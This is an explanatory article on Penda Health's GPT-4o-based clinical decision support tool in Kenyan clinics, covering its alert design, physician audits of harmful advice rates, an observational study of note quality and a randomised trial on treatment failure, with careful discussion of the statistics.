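Penda began with fixed rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the trees may not account for all of the improvement. They also covered only a few conditions, and nobody could write a tree for every complaint a patient might bring. Officers still took incomplete histories and made wrong diagnoses.

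A language model can comment on any complaint, so in February 2024 Penda built one into its medical record system. To get advice, an officer pressed a button and chose one of four prompts to send to GPT-4 with the notes, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. GPT-4 answered the most detailed prompt with several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment.

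Many officers didn't use AI Consult. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, an earlier version of the same evaluation, reports that officers used it in 21.7% of 258,106 consultations between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over those months, and Korom and colleagues put it at about 60% of visits. The evaluation attributes some of the gap to overconfidence. An officer who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask for a second opinion, so a check that works only on request will miss some of the errors where it is most needed.

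### Two audits of the same version

Early on, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the model's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score the remaining case because the notes had too little detail. The team found no unsafe advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of the same version, in which physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the officer's final notes. But officers who used the tool fully removed a risk from their original notes in 118 cases. They changed nothing in 62% of cases.

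Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the audits. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none about once in 3,000 samples. Either the two teams judged harm differently or the model's answers had become worse by July. Penda's team was also evaluating its own product.

The physicians in the larger audit judged that the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of the 1,469 cases, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful recommendations were in answers that agreed with the guidelines overall. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the most common problems were unsuitable drugs (46.2%) and the omission of an important possible diagnosis (31.6%), and a later review found that no patient had been hurt. A reviewer who checks only for agreement with guidelines will miss an unsuitable drug in an answer that otherwise follows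 them.

### A check that runs in the background

In January 2025, Penda released a second version that runs automatically instead of on request. Whenever an officer fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs) and moves to another, the record system sends the notes so far to the model, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means the model found no problem, and the officer sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the officer can click or ignore. Red means a safety risk and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

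OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example. An officer diagnosed a patient with bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count in the same record showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 g per decilitre and very small red cells, a pattern typical of iron deficiency, but the diagnosis didn't mention anaemia. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. A second reader of the same notes can catch this kind of error because the evidence is already in them.

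Penda used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which it guided with written instructions rather than training it on Penda's own data. The instructions describe the clinics, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of notes that should receive each colour. Penda can therefore replace the model easily and make most repairs by rewording the instructions. Models that reason at length before answering might have given better advice, but Penda found that officers needed answers quickly enough to act on them.

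### Faults in the program, and how Penda found them

Penda's staff and its software supplier found some faults before the launch by using the program themselves, and found others only by watching officers at work.

Deciding when to run the check was one of the hardest problems. Penda first considered running the model only when the officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In tests, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient by then, and going back on it was embarrassing. Penda therefore had the check run when the officer leaves a field.

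That change caused a new problem. If a red alert about the main complaint appeared while an officer was still typing the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it moved the cursor out of the notes. The record system then sent the unfinished notes to the model, which flagged them as incomplete and raised another red alert. An officer could get stuck in a series of these alerts. The engineers changed the rule so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggers a new check.

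Penda also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. It added examples to the instructions so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would always trigger one, since an officer can hardly choose tests without them. The model also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than the clinics normally keep, so Penda made the threshold more lenient to avoid alert fatigue. It made a similar change after the launch, when officers received alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

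The first design had only red pop-ups, so it could not flag less serious problems without interrupting officers. Penda added the yellow bell for those problems. It later added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen had been waiting in case an alert was coming.

With so many officers using AI Consult at once, answers took much longer than they had in tests and often arrived too late to be useful. Staff noticed the problem only when they sat in on consultations in the clinics, and the engineers then rewrote the code until answers took less than three seconds on average. The visits were worthwhile because the software's log would have recorded only that an officer ignored an alert, not that the patient had already left the room.

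Part of the remaining problem was that some officers wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, when an alert could no longer help. Penda coached them to type during the consultation.

### Fewer errors, according to people who read the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had it with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in total. (The true total is probably 39,579, the sum of the 20,589 visits they report with AI Consult and the 18,990 without it. OpenAI's account has 20,859 instead of 20,589, and that swap of two digits would give the higher total.) The main analysis used visits from March onwards, after officers had spent a month getting used to the program and Penda had fixed problems with it.

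A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Errors were less common with AI Consult on all four:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
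| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

With AI Consult, there was one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits, and one fewer treatment error for about every 14. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

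That standard was not very consistent. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits. Their agreement on whether an error was present was between 0.22 and 0.29 (Fleiss' κ), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For treatment, this means two physicians gave the same verdict in about 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

This disagreement makes the absolute error rates unreliable, but it does less damage to the comparison between groups, because random mistakes by raters who don't know the groups blur a real difference and rarely create a false one. A systematic preference for longer notes would be more worrying. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and raters who saw only the notes may have mistaken thorough writing for thorough care. Ratings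 of the same kind of notes by GPT-4.1 and o3, two of OpenAI's later models, showed larger reductions than the physicians' ratings did, about 20% for treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this could be because a language model had already assessed those notes during the visit, so officers had in effect written them for a language model.

OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten others worked for Penda. Random assignment and raters who didn't know which group they were rating limit how far these interests can affect the result. The researchers published their analysis code but could not release the patient data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

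The extra checking made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Patients did not clearly benefit in the short run. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond to the follow-up call.

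Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Among patients whom the raters thought had received an unsuitable drug, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only suitable drugs. Patients who leave without the antibiotic they hoped for may look for it elsewhere. A program that prevented needless prescriptions could therefore make this outcome worse.

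### Alerts left in red

Penda mainly tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was still red. An officer can acknowledge a red alert and carry on without changing the plan, in which case the visit counts as "left in red". Changing the plan triggers a new check, which usually comes back yellow or green.

AI Consult ran in silent mode for the officers in the comparison group, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At the start, it was 35% to 40% in both groups. Officers who could see the red alerts were leaving almost as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda's team reviewed the alerts and found that most were sound, so it set out to change how officers responded.

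Respected colleagues at each clinic explained what the program was good and bad at. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert. Penda also told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. After this coaching began, the rate fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

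The reduction in treatment errors grew as well, from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, as did the reduction in diagnostic errors, from 6% to 16%. The estimates for the first month are imprecise, so some of this growth may be chance. Penda had also made the program faster and the alerts more reliable by March. The study therefore shows that the repairs and the coaching together made a difference, but not how much each contributed.

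A measure on which managers rank people invites them to satisfy the measure. Officers can turn a red alert green by examining the patient again, or by typing that they have done so. In Tanzania, as the observers of ePOCT+ found, health workers filled in compulsory fields about examinations they hadn't carried out. Nobody observed consultations at Penda in that way. But the physicians' ratings provide a partial check on whether the colours meant anything:

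| Final colour for that category | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

A red result indicated worse care for diagnosis and treatment. For tests, the colour carried no information about the quality of care, so an officer who ordered more tests to clear a red alert may have gained nothing. The raters still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green.

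#### Did the officers learn?

The first check in each category happens before the officer has seen any advice on that category, so it roughly shows what officers do unprompted. The share of visits in which at least one first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Penda was loosening its thresholds during the first month, but this can't explain the difference, because the same thresholds applied to both groups.

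For treatment alone, the share of first checks that gave a red alert fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers had learned from the advice and were avoiding common mistakes on their own. This would be the middle loop of correction, in which clinicians change what they do next time. Officers may also have learned what to write to keep the screen green, which would improve the figure without improving their judgement. Penda could find out whether this happened by switching the alerts off for a few weeks and having observers watch the consultations. The same test would detect any loss of skill, which longer reliance on the alerts might cause.

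The tenth of officers who left the most alerts in red were doing worse again by the end of the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that these officers had stopped paying attention.

### Two deaths

Staff at Penda can file a report about any event that harmed a patient or might have. They filed 12 reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. Seven reports were about patients of officers with AI Consult, and five were about patients in the comparison group.

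One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer was in the comparison group. In silent mode, AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer never saw them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose officer had AI Consult. It raised several red alerts recommending that the officer check the child's breathing again and give oxygen. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda wasn't yet recording whether officers had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

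Penda's reviewers thought that both deaths might have been preventable if the officers had seen and followed the alerts, though either patient might have died anyway. In both cases the software had detected the danger and nobody acted on it. For the young adult, this was because of the study's design. For the infant, the cause was probably either a technical fault or an officer dismissing the alert. Penda could not tell which, and a hospital would need to respond very differently to each. A program that issues safety warnings should therefore log from its first day whether each warning appeared and who closed it.

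Four of the other reports, two from each group, also involved alerts that might have prevented or reduced harm. In three reports from the AI Consult group, the model missed the problem: a child's wrongly diagnosed stomach ulcer, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy and a positive test for the bacterium *H. pylori*. In the remaining three, the notes contained too little information for any check to work.

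Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult's advice caused no harm in any of these cases. This is weak evidence of safety, because voluntary reports miss most adverse events. A patient who had a bad reaction to a drug the model suggested might have gone to another clinic.

### The randomised trial

A trial that followed immediately was designed to test whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which now used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research, and two of the researchers hold stock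 options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an unsuitable prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

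Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure were therefore lower with AI Consult after adjustment, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. Neither difference is statistically significant.

#### How the two figures can disagree

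The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the officers in the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with it and 585 saw one without. If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to come back unwell, whatever their officer did, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

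An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 49 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

Failures are less common with AI at each clinic but more common with AI overall, because three-quarters of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic largely compares similar patients, so the adjusted result is the better guide. Agweyu and colleagues do not report failures for each clinic, so the uneven split of patients between clinics is a likely but unproven explanation of the reversal. Differences between individual officers could also have contributed.

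KIOS reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant because failures were so rare. The AI group actually had eight more patients with treatment failures, though readers will naturally take the quoted phrase to mean it had fewer. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio, a statistical model's estimate of the difference if the clinics and officers had been comparable. The interval around it runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. A claim based on the raw figures that failures rose by 8% would be no better supported.

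In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They also report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. These clinic estimates are not independent, because the method calculates each one partly from the results of all the other clinics. With so few failures at any one clinic, this pulls the estimates towards the common average, and most of them would favour AI Consult even if the clinics' own data were mixed.

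### Better notes and unchanged prescriptions

The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for completeness. These gains are too large to attribute to chance. They also agree with the 2025 study, even though this panel was Kenyan and OpenAI had not chosen it.

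The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told KIOS that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is rarely wrong. In the 2025 survey, officers complained of red alerts about injections for patients who were vomiting too much to swallow pills, even when the notes gave the reason for the injection. Officers who follow only part of an alert may therefore be using good judgement, though the panel evidently thought most were not.

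AI Consult changed what officers prescribed much less than what they wrote. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received an antibiotic with AI Consult and 79% without it. The share treated correctly was 42% with AI Consult and 46% without it. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, start treating it, or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. In Tanzania, antibiotic prescriptions fell by two-thirds when clinicians followed ePOCT+. But those clinics also received blood tests that helped to tell which children needed antibiotics, whereas AI Consult could use only the information the officer already had.

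However, only 315 patients had a high enough temperature to be included in these comparisons, and the interval for correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.48 to 1.55) is consistent with a substantial improvement or deterioration. Spending on antibiotics across all patients gives a more precise estimate. It was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, out of an average of $3.85. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the saving may reflect cheaper antibiotics as well as fewer of them. But better wording in the notes can't explain the saving, because it is based on what patients paid for drugs.

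### Why rare outcomes need over 100,000 patients

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few interventions in primary care achieve that much. To detect a smaller effect, or an effect on something rarer, a trial has to be far larger. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

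Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large.

About 0.4% of the patients without AI Consult were hospitalized or died. Suppose the program could lower this to 0.3%, a reduction of a quarter. Then *p*₁ is 0.004 and *p*₂ is 0.003, and the formula gives about 55,000 patients per group, or 110,000 in all. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so another patient of that officer adds less information than a patient of a new one. The trial's planners allowed for this by multiplying the total by 1.5, to get about 164,000.

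At the trial's actual size, the same reduction would mean about 15 hospital admissions and deaths instead of 20, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The trial recorded 14 with AI Consult and 17 without it.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told KIOS that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. His estimate rests on slightly different assumptions but is of the same order. At the trial's enrolment rate, reaching 164,000 would take almost four years, and by then few people would care whether a May 2025 version of GPT-4o had worked. The team decided not to extend the trial.

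The trial was too small even for treatment failure, which is more common. It would have needed about 39,000 patients to have an 80% chance of confirming a 23% fall, from 2.0% to 1.54%.

### A small trial, ignored advice or better notes

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but that doesn't show there was one. A 23% fall in treatment failures would be surprisingly large, since treatment errors fell by 13% in the 2025 study. If half of all treatment failures result from such errors and the rest from illnesses that would have persisted under the best care, failures would fall by about 6.5%, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 18.7. A trial would need more than half a million patients to confirm a fall that small. Even if errors caused every failure, a 13% fall in errors would be unlikely to produce a 23% fall in failures unless AI Consult was much better at preventing dangerous errors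 than trivial ones.

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The 2025 study supports this, since physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone still felt unwell after a week. A needless antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold goes away. The harms are wasted money, side effects and the spread of resistant bacteria, and a count of treatment failures over 14 days would miss most of these.

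Officers may also have acted on too little of the advice for it to help. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use AI Consult, because they wanted to know how it performs in ordinary care. In the 2025 study, officers resolved more of their red alerts only after Penda started to coach them and compare them with each other. The panel's judgement that 72% of responses to red alerts were unjustified also suggests that officers did too little with the advice. But they didn't ignore it, since they followed at least part of it in three-quarters of cases. Comparing patients whose officers followed an alert with patients whose officers didn't would have the same weakness as the TREWS study of sepsis alerts, because nobody randomised the response. Penda could instead give every officer AI Consult and randomly choose half of them for coaching.

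The groups may have been more alike than the researchers intended. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at nearly the same clinics. Unless officers were assigned to the same groups as before, some in the comparison group had already used AI Consult for months and may have kept what they learned. Officers could also pass on advice to others at the same clinic, and a faulty setting briefly gave AI Consult to some officers who weren't supposed to have it. All of this would make AI Consult look less effective than it is.

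Officers may have written better notes while giving much the same care. The program responds only to what the officer types, so typing more is the quickest way to clear its alerts. In both studies, the clearest improvements were in ratings of the notes. Results that depend less on the notes, such as prescriptions for fever, changed little or not at all. But antibiotic spending did fall, and some patients clearly received different care. Njeri told KIOS about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. The program showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a suggestion to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who found a heart defect. The program can therefore change care, but one case is not enough to tell how often it does.

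Someone has to examine patients independently to tell whether their care has improved or only the notes have. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then saw the same patients and compared the plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests showed who had certain common diseases. After the feedback, health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said they were very satisfied with the advice. Only the examinations and tests can show whether the new prescriptions were better than the old ones, though most evaluations would treat the satisfaction and frequent changes as signs of success.

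The evidence from Nairobi suggests that AI Consult improved what officers recorded and planned and probably changed some of their treatment, but its effect on patients' recovery was too small for this trial to measure. The trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. It found no sign of frequent serious harm, but it was too small to detect rare harm.

### Whether to keep using it

After the 2025 study but before the trial was over, Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told TIME that the company probably wouldn't want its clinicians to work entirely without AI Consult.

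Penda will also have to check later versions largely by itself. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Penda can replace GPT-4o with another model without the regulator's approval. A more capable model might miss fewer errors, but it might also raise more red alerts and undo months of work on the thresholds. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymous notes, the model's advice and the physicians' ratings for the 2,000 visits they reviewed. Penda could test a new model on those notes, then in silent mode at the clinics, before any officer sees its advice.

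The price makes the decision easier. GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, or roughly $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. If the saving on antibiotics is real, it would more than cover this. If AI Consult prevents just one treatment failure in every 1,000 visits, the model costs $40 for each failure prevented, not counting the coaching, the engineers and the officers' time. Even if it prevents none, Penda still gets better medical notes, which the next clinician to see the patient can use.
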